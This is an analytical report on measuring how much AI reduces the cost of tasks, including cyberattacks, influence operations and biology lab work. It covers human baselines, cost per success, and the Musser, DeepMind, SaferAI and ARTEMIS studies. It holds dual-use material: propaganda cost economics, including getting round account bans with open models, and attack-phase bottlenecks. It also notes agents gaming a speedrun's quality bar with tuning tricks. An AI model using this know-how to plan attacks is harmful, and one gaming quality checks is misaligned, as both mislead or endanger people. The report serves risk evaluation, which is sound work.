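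The two studies therefore disagree far more about GPT-2 than about recent models, as one would expect if the errors in their human times varied with task length. But Lyptus also used different tasks and more recent methods for running the models, so the human times can't be assumed to explain the whole difference. The agreement between the first study's five months and the second's 5.7 months is also less reassuring than it looks, because the second figure excludes every model released before 2024.

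### Whether research on effort applies to evaluators

Most research on effort estimates studies people predicting how long their own work will take. Evaluators estimate how long someone else would take, often on a task that the evaluators designed or already know how to solve, so the same errors may not carry over.

Some of the usual reasons for optimistic estimates should be weaker for evaluators, who aren't bidding for the work and don't choose tasks because the estimate looks low. People may also be less optimistic about others than about themselves. Students were less optimistic when they predicted the dates others would finish an assignment, but that doesn't show that evaluators overestimate hours of work.

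Knowing a task's solution probably lowers estimates of how long the task takes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that when nobody has completed one of METR's tasks, the task's creator or an author familiar with it forecasts its length. The creator of a puzzle knows which approach works and can easily forget how long a stranger would spend on the approaches that don't. The experienced voicemail users who underestimated how long novices would need seem to have made a similar mistake. For harmful tasks, this would make the baseline too low, particularly when experts estimate novices' times.

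Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind dealt with part of this problem when they estimated the cost of whole cyberattacks. They asked ten of Google's security experts how many days of work and how much money it would take to replicate well-known past attacks. All ten had to imagine the same person, a Google security expert of median skill working without AI. The experts gave a range for each phase of an attack, and a second expert then reviewed the figures or compared them with their own.

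Specifying who is doing the task should prevent one expert from imagining a top performer and another a beginner. Estimating each phase separately should also help them avoid leaving out parts of the job. But the experts estimated the time needed to copy an attack whose method was already public. That baseline is suitable for an imitator but would be too low for someone attempting a new attack, who would first have to discover a method that worked.

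Estimates are also likely to be low because an expert asked how long a task takes will probably imagine somebody succeeding at it. If half of real attackers would give up after 20 hours and the other half would succeed in 20, attackers would spend an average of 40 hours per success, not 20.

Other pressures could push estimates up. An evaluator who knows that several professionals tried a task and failed may overcompensate with a very high estimate. Researchers who built a set of difficult tasks may also want to believe that the tasks take a long time, since a model that does "a week's work" attracts more attention than one that does a day's. A company testing its own model against a danger threshold has the opposite interest, because a shorter human time makes the reduction in cost look smaller. These pressures are plausible, but the evidence here doesn't show that they have affected any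 particular estimate.

Random error seems, if anything, larger for evaluators. A fifth of METR's estimates were wrong by more than a factor of four, while older studies of other kinds of work found an average error of 20–30%. The kind of work may explain part of the difference. A developer can leave out a feature to finish on time, but someone looking for a flaw in a computer system can't shorten the task that way, and may find the flaw in ten minutes or not until the next day. METR's participants were also new to the tasks, while many people in the older studies were estimating work in their own field.

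METR's comparison is the most direct evidence on how well AI evaluators estimate, but it mainly measures how widely their estimates vary. The model METR fitted treats an estimate as equally likely to be too high or too low, so the comparison doesn't settle which of the biases above is stronger. The comparison also covers mostly software tasks, and it can't be checked far beyond a working day or two. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* looked at the 96 tasks in METR's two main collections that people were timed on, and found none longer than 18.5 hours. There is therefore no direct evidence for the long projects that the most serious claims depend on, and METR's tasks include none of the laboratory work that matters for biological weapons.

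AISI is well placed to test whether estimated hours for cybersecurity tasks are too high or too low, because it has already timed experts on more than a third of its tasks. It could ask other experts to estimate the hours for those tasks without seeing the measured times, then compare the estimates with the measured times. Half of the estimators could read the solution first, which would show how much knowing the answer changes the estimates.

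## Counting every cost of success

Hours of work, even when measured accurately, are only part of the cost of a job. The council also pays for data, software and checking the bus report, and sometimes for a report it has to reject. The table adds up these costs at invented prices. An analyst earning $50 an hour spends 20 hours writing without AI and 10 with it. The council rejects one report in ten without AI and one in five with it. After each rejection, it pays for the writing and checking again.

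| Cost per accepted report | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | $1,000 | $500 |
| Supervision and checking | $170 | $260 |
| Learning the tools, spread over many reports | $40 | $100 |
| Bought data | $200 | $200 |
| Software and computing | $20 | $50 |
| Redoing rejected reports | $130 | $190 |
| Total | $1,560 | $1,300 |

AI halves the cost of writing, but it lowers the full cost only from $1,560 to $1,300, a ratio of 1.2. The data cost the same with or without AI, so they don't affect the $260 saving, but leaving them out would raise the ratio to 1.24.

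The cost of learning to use a model is spread over the tasks people use it for, so staff who use it for a single report have to recover the whole cost from that report. The cost of tools is spread in the same way. Irregular points out that an attacker who invests in good tools may pay less per attempt than the evaluator did, while one who can't reproduce the evaluator's setup will pay more.

The human baseline should also include time spent on failed attempts. In July 2026, METR published interviews with two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. They had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. One spent about 20 hours looking for the improvement behind a single record, although implementing an idea could take as little as 10 minutes. A baseline that counted only the work on successful ideas would be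 far too low.

Checking the output can cost more than all the other steps of using AI. In the professional tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues studied, reviewing one of the model's results cost $86 on average and took 27% as long as doing the task by hand. Even instant and flawless drafts would make the work only 3.7 times faster. Lijo calculates that a professional who asks GPT-5 once and reviews the draft works between 1.12 times faster, if they have to redo every rejected draft from scratch, and 3.56 times faster, if rejected drafts take no time to fix. Both figures assume that the reviewer notices every mistake.

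### Expected cost per success

Irregular's expected cost per success is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Suppose the council asks a model for a bus timetable that meets a long list of conditions. Each attempt costs $5 and has a 10% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the council will need ten on average, at a cost of $50. It has about an even chance of succeeding within seven attempts ($35), but there is about a one-in-ten chance that the first 22 attempts ($110) will all fail.

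The $50 doesn't include checking. If a planner spends $10 worth of time checking each timetable, the cost per success triples to $150. If a computer program can check the conditions, the cost stays close to $50. A program can also check many hacking tests, because the model finds a hidden piece of text that confirms its success. Checking a plan for a laboratory procedure is more like the planner's work, and could mean carrying out the procedure.

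Whether repeated attempts are independent matters as much as the success rate. A 10% success rate over ten different timetables could mean that the model has a small chance of solving each one, or that it always solves one and never solves the other nine. In the second case, further attempts at those nine would waste money. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart only by running the model several times on each timetable.

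Evaluators can also understate the expected cost of a success by quoting the cost of a successful run. In Irregular's two tests, successful runs cost $2.87 and $7.15 on average, while the expected costs per success were $224 and $965, or 78 and 135 times as much. Successful runs tend to cost less than failed ones because the model stops when it reaches the goal, whereas a failing model often continues until it reaches the limit.

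The same calculation applies to people, so the human baseline should include the hours of analysts who fail. Comparing the AI's expected cost with the hours of successful analysts alone would make the AI look less useful than it is.

Irregular recommends that when a model never succeeds, evaluators report how much they spent before giving up, since a failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence that the model can't do the task than a failure after $2. It also suggests reporting the number of tokens, because prices change. A challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year, and a reader with the token count can work out the new price.

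### Musser's model of human writers and AI drafts

For one harmful activity, a published model puts labour, checking, failed drafts and computing into a single formula. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, asked when AI would save money for propagandists who need large numbers of short social media posts. In the model, an AI writes the drafts and a person approves or rejects each one. This is cheaper than paying people to write when

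(w ÷ (α × L) + IC) ÷ p < w ÷ L

- w is the hourly wage.
- L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour.
- α is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post.
- IC is the computing cost of a draft.
- p is the share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit.

The right side is the cost of writing a post by hand. The left side is the cost of generating and reviewing a draft, divided by the share of drafts that are usable. This gives the expected cost per usable draft, including review.

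In a harmless example of the formula, a clerk earning $24 an hour writes 12 notices about bus diversions in an hour, at $2 each. The clerk reviews AI drafts four times as fast, so each review costs $0.50, and the computing costs $0.01 per draft. If half the drafts are usable, a notice costs $0.51 ÷ 0.5, or $1.02, and the cost ratio is just under 2. The AI saves money if more than about a quarter of its drafts are usable. When computing is this cheap, the break-even share is about 1 ÷ α.

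Musser didn't know the true values for propagandists, so the model drew them at random from plausible ranges 10,000 times. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour, both taken mainly from press reports about Russian operations between 2014 and 2022. On average, AI became cheaper once 25% of its drafts were usable (95% interval 12% to 51%). With 75% usable, it cut the cost of a post by about two thirds, a cost ratio of about 3. Over ten million posts, this saved $3 million (interval $430,000 to $9.4 million).

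Nearly all the uncertainty about the break-even point came from α, the speed of reviewing. Musser had no data on how fast propagandists review drafts and based the range of 2 to 10 on studies of programmers using AI suggestions. Someone reading a one-line post may work much faster than a programmer checking code.

The prices and models are also out of date, since Musser used OpenAI's 2023 price for GPT-4. Cheaper computing would hardly change the result, because the reviewer's wages were most of the cost. Better drafts would change it more, but even if every draft were usable, the cost ratio couldn't exceed α as long as a person still read each one.

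Removing the reviewer would make a much larger difference. Musser put the average cost at $0.44 for a post written by hand and about $0.01 for an AI-written post that nobody reviewed, a ratio of 44. In 2023, Musser thought most operations would still want a person to check the posts. That is less certain with the models of late 2026, so the formula is now more useful than the numbers.

Safeguards can add to the cost of using AI. Musser assumed that a company would sometimes detect a propagandist and block the account, adding half an hour to two hours of work each time. But if the propagandist could switch to a freely downloadable model that produced usable drafts 70% of the time instead of 75%, the company's monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of ten million posts, roughly a quarter of the $3 million saving.

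### How the budget changes the answer

An evaluator also has to decide how much a model may spend on each attempt. The table continues the timetable example with invented success rates and assumes every attempt uses its full budget.

| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0% | No successes |
| $5 | 10% | $50 |
| $10 | 25% | $40 |
| $40 | 40% | $100 |

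The model never has time to finish on a $1 budget. It succeeds most often on $40, but much of that money goes into attempts that went wrong early on. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found this pattern on difficult hacking tasks, where the cost per success fell and then rose as the budget grew. An attacker can choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, so an evaluator who tests only one budget will probably overstate the cost of an attack.

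A low token budget can also hide a capability. *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested completed "The Last Ones", its simulated network attack, with a budget below about 30 million tokens. A test limited to 10 million tokens would have found no successes, so it could not have given a finite cost for an attack that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. On AISI's separate set of shorter hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Even at the higher limit, the average run cost about $10 and every run cost less than $60.

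A larger token budget can raise a model's success rate but also increase the number of tokens used per success. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at two million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If these were the rates for independent attempts at a single task, the small budget would use at most 40 million tokens per success on average (2 million ÷ 0.05). The large budget would use about 117 million on failed attempts alone, assuming they ran to the limit. The large budget is worthwhile for tasks that the model can't solve at all with the small one.

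As in the Lyptus study, the token budget also affects time horizons. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the newest models' 80% time horizon on AISI's hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper.

AISI measured the tokens used by the successful run that needed the fewest, and found that they grew no faster than the human time. Doubling the human time multiplied the tokens by between about 1.6 and 2, depending on the set of tasks. If total costs grew the same way, AI's cost relative to a human's would be no higher on long tasks than on short ones. But this count leaves out failed runs, which are usually more common on long tasks.

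For a single model near the limit of its abilities, the picture can be quite different. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a METR chart to estimate what models cost per hour of human work they replaced. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take people 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human engineer. These figures are for attempts with a 50% success rate. If failures cost as much as successes, the cost ratios are:

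- 45-minute tasks: $90 for an engineer ÷ about $20 per AI success, or 4.6.
- Two-hour tasks: $240 for an engineer ÷ $480 per AI success, or 0.5.

So the same model was far cheaper than a person on one length of task and twice as expensive on another. Ord suspects that the chart's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates, and perhaps several times too high, but a pricing error would change both ratios by the same factor and leave the ninefold gap between them. GPT-5 is also no longer a leading model. Computing can also cost very little. RAND's agents solved all its practice challenges for less than $20.

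### METR's expenditure horizon

In the same July 2026 study, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and people would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent does better, and above it people do. The measure assumes that agents run out of useful ideas sooner than people. If that stops being true, there will be no such budget.

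METR calculated the horizon for the NanoGPT speedrun. From the interviews and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind past records, it concluded that people needed about 16 hours to make training 1% faster. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then let six models each work alone, spending up to $10,000 per run on the model and experiments. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and the other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

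These results depend heavily on the human baseline. The table shows how the horizons of the two newest models change with the assumed human cost.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If the human cost is ten times higher, Opus 4.8's horizon is 120 times higher, but the cost ratio for a given improvement is only ten times higher. The horizon therefore greatly magnifies an error in the baseline. METR acknowledges this sensitivity and considers the comparison between models more reliable than the dollar amounts.

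The human baseline is probably too low. METR counted an average of 24 hours per record, but this excluded time spent thinking and talking about ideas. One contributor estimated that this took another 500 hours over the year, or about 28 hours for each of their 18 records. METR also left out the cost of people's experiments but included the cost of the agents' experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. This omission matters less, because the two contributors spent only $3,000–4,000 each on computing for all their records.

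The quality standard has the opposite effect. METR's horizons include every improvement that held up when METR repeated the measurements, but the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rest relied on tricks such as tuning the program closely to the exact target.

An expenditure horizon is the amount of spending at which people catch up with an agent, so it differs from a cost ratio. Suppose an agent makes a 1% improvement for $500 and then finds nothing more, while people need $2,500 for each 1%. The cost ratio for the first 1% is 5, but the expenditure horizon is $2,500. The agent saves $2,000 before it makes sense to switch to people, and METR calls this amount the "cost saving". METR compared agents working alone with people working alone, so these measures don't show how much an agent would help a person.

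### From one task to a whole operation

As with the survey of bus passengers, a large saving on one task may hardly change the cost of the whole job. If a job costs $100 and AI makes a fifth of it ten times cheaper, that fifth falls from $20 to $2. The total falls to $82, which is a saving of 18% and a cost ratio of 1.22. Even if AI did that fifth for nothing, the ratio would be only 1.25. In general,

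overall cost ratio = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

where f is the part's share of the original cost and s is the cost ratio for that part. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) has a similar invented example from software. Writing the code takes 20 of 100 units of time and gathering evidence that it works takes 70. Writing the code 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.23 times faster.

To meet Google's old cyber threshold, AI would have to make a whole operation ten times cheaper, which means cutting its cost by 90%. It couldn't do that by helping only with phases that made up half the cost. The same limit applies to Musser's result, because propagandists also have to maintain networks of fake accounts, which Musser says often costs more than writing the posts.

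The formula can understate the effect of AI when a step often fails. Suppose the last fifth of the $100 job fails half the time, and each failure means starting the whole job again. The expected cost per success is then $200. If AI makes that step ten times cheaper and completely reliable, the cost falls to $82, and the ratio of the old cost to the new one is 2.4. If someone couldn't do a step at any price, AI that makes it possible changes whether they can do the job at all, as well as what it costs.

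### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

To judge the effect on a whole attack, an evaluator needs to know how much each phase costs. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework based on how statisticians measure inflation. Statisticians follow the price of a basket of typical goods, and the framework does the same for typical cyberattacks. It has four stages:

1. Choose a representative set of attack chains, each a sequence of phases from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal.
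2. Find the bottlenecks, the phases that are especially expensive or difficult.
3. Test how far AI reduces the cost of the bottlenecks, for example by comparing its time with that of a person without AI.
4. Combine the results into a "cost differential score" for the model.

For the first stage, Rodriguez and colleagues selected seven kinds of attack based on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. To check the bottlenecks, they used the ten experts' estimates of what it would take to repeat 13 past attacks. They converted days of work into money at a salary of $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost.

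Weaponization, the phase in which attackers prepare their tools, was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%. By the formula above, making a phase that accounts for 36% of the cost ten times cheaper would give an overall ratio of only about 1.5. However, these averages can depend heavily on a single attack. The final phase cost $525,000 on average in the attacks where it was a bottleneck, but only $16,500 when the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 is excluded.

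Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, now long out of date, on 50 hacking challenges linked to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. It succeeded on 40% of the challenges that tested avoiding detection and related skills, but only 6.25% of those that tested exploiting vulnerabilities. The paper uses a colour-coded chart without numbers to show potential cost reductions for each phase, and it doesn't report a cost differential score for any model.

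The framework therefore has costs for the phases without AI and a model's success rates on related puzzles, but no way to convert those success rates into costs. A 40% success rate could mean a large saving or none, depending on what each attempt costs and what a person would charge for the same work. The framework is a sensible plan for measuring the cost of an attack, but it does not yet provide that measurement.

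A fixed basket can also understate how much AI lowers attackers' costs. Economists face the same problem when they measure inflation. When one product becomes cheaper, people buy more of it and less of the others, so they save more than a fixed basket shows. Attackers could likewise switch to the methods that AI has made cheapest. Rodriguez and colleagues expect this and plan to keep updating the basket.

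### Expert estimates for steps that nobody can test

Some steps can't be part of any trial. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, point out that nobody could run a realistic uplift study of a state's best hackers spying on a real target. In their nine cyber risk models, they therefore use expert judgement to connect the tests that evaluators can run with real attacks.

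Each model divides an attack into steps, such as initial access and lateral movement (spreading through a network). For each step, experts estimate the chance of success if all the earlier steps have succeeded. They first see an estimate for attackers without useful AI, then give new estimates for attackers whose AI can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. Multiplying the chances for all the steps gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

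Multiplication also compounds errors. If each of an attack's five steps is estimated to have an 80% chance of success, the estimate for the whole attack is 33%. If the true chance for each step is 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time. Underestimating each step by ten points therefore nearly halves the overall estimate.

Murray and colleagues asked human experts about only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware attacks on small companies. They approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make as many as 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, discuss them with the others and then revise them. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was only a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

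For the other eight models, a language model simulated five experts with different backgrounds. When Murray and colleagues tried this on the ransomware model, the simulated experts' estimates of each step's chance of success were on average within 6% of the human experts' estimates. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Overall, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk, sometimes more than ten times larger. This gives some support for using simulated experts to estimate the chance that a step succeeds, but hardly any for using them to estimate the total risk.

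These are models of risk, so they don't estimate what an attack costs the attacker. They do estimate one part of the cost ratio, though. If attackers can retry independently, then

cost ratio = (cost per attempt without AI ÷ cost per attempt with AI) × (chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without AI)

Murray and colleagues call the second fraction, the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, "efficacy uplift". If AI doubled the chance of success and cut the cost of each attempt by a third, the cost ratio would be 3. Google DeepMind's experts estimated the cost of repeating an attack without AI, which could help estimate the numerator of the first fraction. Neither study measured the denominator, the cost of a real attempt with AI.

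*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that such estimates are better supported in cybersecurity, where experts can consult decades of records, than in biology, where they have to imagine attacks that have never happened. But the advantage may be smaller than it sounds, since Murray and colleagues found little data on how often each step succeeds, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often don't report attacks.

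Recruiting more experts would help, but few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack, and their time is expensive. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted to find out whether language models could replace these experts, although some worried about the lack of evidence that this works. Murray and colleagues recommend testing simulated experts on questions whose answers are known. Good results would justify more trust in their estimates for similar steps, but much less for a state's most secret operations, because nobody outside the state can check those estimates against the real answers.

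## Reporting a claim and checking someone else's

Most people who read that an AI makes a task four times cheaper can't repeat the study. They have to judge the figure from the published report, so the report needs to explain where the costs with and without the AI came from.

### What a report should contain

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for company reports on their models. Three of them apply when a company compares its model with people:

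- **The people.** The report should give their number, their qualifications and how the evaluator recruited them. If all the experts came from one research group, it should disclose that too.
- **The results.** Human scores need a measure of uncertainty. The report should also mention any difference between the test that people took and the one the AI took, for example if experts answered only the questions in their own field.
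- **The conditions.** These include the time allowed, the time people actually spent on a typical question, the resources they could use and what they were paid for doing well.

The company's own report has to include all this, even if someone else measured and published the baseline. A company without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for sets of chemistry and biology questions that a model answers by itself. STREAM assesses only how a test is reported, so a company could get full marks for honestly describing a bad test.

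Several of the baseline items draw on *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines* (Wei and colleagues, 2025). Wei and colleagues advise calculating in advance how many people a baseline needs. They also criticize some companies for calling a model "above human average" without defining which humans they mean.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines for designing and reporting trials that compare people working with and without AI. It recommends that researchers choose one main outcome, register their plan before collecting data, grade both groups by the same criteria and disclose any support from a company whose product they are testing.

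The paper also suggests a standard form for stating a result. A result from an invented trial of the bus report would read: "Among transport analysts writing a bus report, access to the model reduced the average time by 10 hours (95% interval 6 to 14), compared with internet search alone, over one month. Claims about other staff or tasks would need further evidence." A claim that doesn't fit this form usually goes beyond what the study showed.

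The two sets of guidance agree on the essentials: a clear description of the participants, the same measures for both sides of the comparison, a statement of uncertainty and rules fixed in advance. They differ most on openness. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, lets companies withhold dangerous details, while the trial guidelines favour publishing data, materials and prompts. STREAM also gives half a point for partial compliance, whereas under the trial guidelines strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. Perfect randomisation, for example, can't make up for measuring the wrong outcome.

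Paskov and colleagues, whose work RAND published, identify practical problems rather than provide a checklist. Their interviewees struggled because models change during a study, the tools people ordinarily use also change, and participants can access AI outside the study.

Neither checklist has an item on whether human hours were timed or estimated, or on the cost of an AI's failed attempts. An evaluator could follow either one completely and still publish a cost ratio that readers can't check.

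### How well company reports comply

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three company reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. They chose companies that were among the most open. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question and stating what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

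Individual tests did worse. The best-reported test in OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. The figures were 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology test but no human scores, while the other two companies gave human scores but no confidence intervals. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's chart, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The original chart showed only that the model beat earlier Gemini models.

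Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the added virology baseline also has a problem, because the experts had to identify every correct answer to a question while Gemini only had to pick one. This difference can greatly affect a comparison. On the easier version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so o3 seemed to be no improvement, but on the harder version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

These reports predate STREAM, so they show what companies disclosed without a standard to follow. Reed and colleagues also left out human uplift trials, which were rare at the time. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed one for only one of seven companies. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that companies gave too little information to interpret any of their biological tests except the automatically graded question sets. The Future of Life Institute's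 *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that companies had by then published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

### Reading a ratio and its interval

A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows why a ratio needs an interval. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day procedure with bacteria. All ten had internet access, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. The table uses each participant's results.

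| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished every step at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 | 40 points |
| Finished every step within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 | 20 points |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 | 20 points |

"AI triples novices' success" would be an accurate headline for the first row, but a rough 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.45 to 20, so the data are compatible with AI halving people's success or multiplying it by 20. If AI made no difference, randomly dividing these ten people would still produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

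The interval looks lopsided because uncertainty in a ratio works by multiplication. Here, the lower end is 3 divided by about 6.6, and the upper end is 3 multiplied by the same number. A reader should check whether the interval includes 1, which means no difference, and whether it includes the threshold that matters for the decision.

An interval usually covers only chance variation, so it can be narrow even when a guessed baseline has made the ratio badly wrong.

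The trial guidelines also recommend reporting results in their original units, because a ratio alone doesn't show the absolute size of the change. A rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.3% and a rise from 20% to 60% are both threefold, but the first adds 2 successes per 1,000 attempts and the second adds 400.

### When a study finds no effect

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes an early RAND study of biological attack planning that used models from summer 2023. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to work with or without a language model and found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were (p = 0.64).

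The p-value of 0.64 means that if the model had no effect, a difference at least as large as the observed one would still turn up 64% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 64% chance of no effect. A study with 15 teams has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about one and a half times the standard deviation, the typical spread in scores between teams, so RAND could easily have missed an effect large enough to worry people.

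To claim that a model gives no meaningful uplift, an evaluator has to decide beforehand how much would be meaningful and then show that the whole interval lies below that threshold. Suppose the council cares about savings of 1.5 times or more. A measured ratio of 1.1 rules that out if its interval runs from 0.95 to 1.3, but not if it runs from 0.6 to 2. A careless report could describe both results as "no significant effect". The trial guidelines recommend considering this approach, known as equivalence testing, when researchers expect little or no effect.

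### Rules fixed in advance

An evaluator who measures 20 unrelated outcomes, none of which the AI affects, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. This is another reason to choose the main outcome in advance. McCaslin and colleagues also want companies to state which results would have led them to rate the model as more dangerous, and whether they told a credible outsider this beforehand. Amazon's rule for material uplift, for instance, was specific enough that readers could tell whether a result met it.

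The trial guidelines set a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI. This reduces the chance of a false alarm across 20 outcomes from 64% to about 10%. The stricter level makes sense for a company that wants to advertise how much its product helps, but for a dangerous capability, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake, and a stricter level makes that more likely. A company could pass its own test by demanding stronger evidence of danger than a small trial can supply. The guidelines partly guard against this by telling researchers to report exact p-values and treat them as degrees of evidence, so a result at 2% would still count as some evidence.

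### How many people a trial needs

The trial guidelines advise researchers with no better information to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting such an effect requires about 170 to 300 people per group at the 0.5% significance level, or about 100 to 175 at the 5% level. Few uplift trials have been that large.

The Los Alamos researchers propose a different rule, based on how persistent the imagined attacker is. The group with AI should have about 1/p people, where p is the chance that the attacker would give up on the AI after a failure. For an attacker with a 1% chance of giving up each time, that means at least 100 people.

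An attacker who keeps trying can succeed even if each attempt will probably fail. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the attacker has a 1% chance of quitting after each failure, they will eventually succeed about half the time. A trial of five people, each making one attempt, would almost certainly produce no successes and could make the attacker look harmless.

The rule is a useful minimum, but 100 people are not really enough. If the success rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that all 100 fail, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires about 300 people. The rule also covers only the group with AI. Without a control group of similar size, nobody can tell whether the AI was responsible for a success.

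The Los Alamos researchers don't think formal hypothesis tests suit this kind of study, because people vary too much in ability and motivation. They would rather record in detail where each person gets stuck. Doing this in early trials, they found that a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A developer or safety team could act on that observation without a p-value. But someone who wants to publish a ratio, or to say that a model is below a threshold, still needs enough participants to estimate it.

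### A table for checking a claim

The table lists six things to look for. The fifth row relies on Irregular's advice about the expected cost per success.

| Check | Questions to ask | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison condition | What could people use without the AI? Did anyone check that the control group had no AI? | McCaslin and colleagues; trial guidelines |
| People | How many were there, what were their qualifications, and how did the evaluator recruit and pay them? | McCaslin and colleagues |
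| Quality bar | Did the same standard apply to both sides, and did the evaluator set it in advance? | Trial guidelines |
| Source of hours | Did somebody time the work? Does the time include pauses and preparation? | McCaslin and colleagues; trial guidelines |
| Costs counted | Does the cost include failed attempts and the work of checking results? | Irregular |
| Uncertainty | Is there an interval, and how many people or runs is it based on? | McCaslin and colleagues; trial guidelines |

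If the hours are estimates, a reader should also ask whether the estimators saw the AI's time first and whether anyone compared some of their estimates with timed work.

### Applying it to the ARTEMIS study

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (December 2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues compared AI agents with ten penetration testers, professionals who look for security flaws with the owner's permission. They tested a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers built an agent system called ARTEMIS, in which one AI model directs several others.

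Of the two versions of ARTEMIS tested, one used GPT-5 throughout and the other used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to the paper's summary, ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and "certain ARTEMIS variants" cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional.

The version of the agent that came second, beating nine of the ten professionals, cost $59 an hour, about the same as a person. The $18-an-hour version beat only five, but a reader could easily conclude that it had beaten nine.

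Even for a single version, an hourly rate can't support a claim about the cost of finding a flaw, because it leaves out how many flaws the agent finds in an hour. The paper reports enough to estimate the cost per flaw. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted towards the results, so the table assumes they spent money at a steady rate. The human rows show the average professional, first at $60 an hour, which corresponds to an average US salary, and then at the flat $2,000 each participant received.

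| | Valid findings | Cost of ten hours | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 version | 6 | $182 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed version | 9 | $590 | $66 |
| Professional, at average salary | 6.9 | $600 | $87 |
| Professional, at the fee paid | 6.9 | $2,000 | $290 |

ARTEMIS was between 1.3 and 9.5 times cheaper per valid finding than a professional, depending on the version of ARTEMIS and the professional's price. Comparing hourly rates alone would make the cheaper version 3.3 times cheaper than a professional and the better version almost exactly the same price. The size of the saving depends mostly on which costs the reader counts.

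The most important cost missing from the table is that of checking the reports. Each version of ARTEMIS reported 11 flaws. Five of the GPT-5 version's reports were false, as were two of the mixed version's. The ten professionals made only two false reports between them. If a security engineer paid $60 an hour needed an hour to check each report, the cost per valid finding would rise to about $140 for both versions of ARTEMIS and $149 for the professionals, nearly eliminating the saving. The hour is a guess, but anyone who wants to fix the flaws must pay for some checking. An attacker might identify false reports more cheaply by trying to exploit the flaws.

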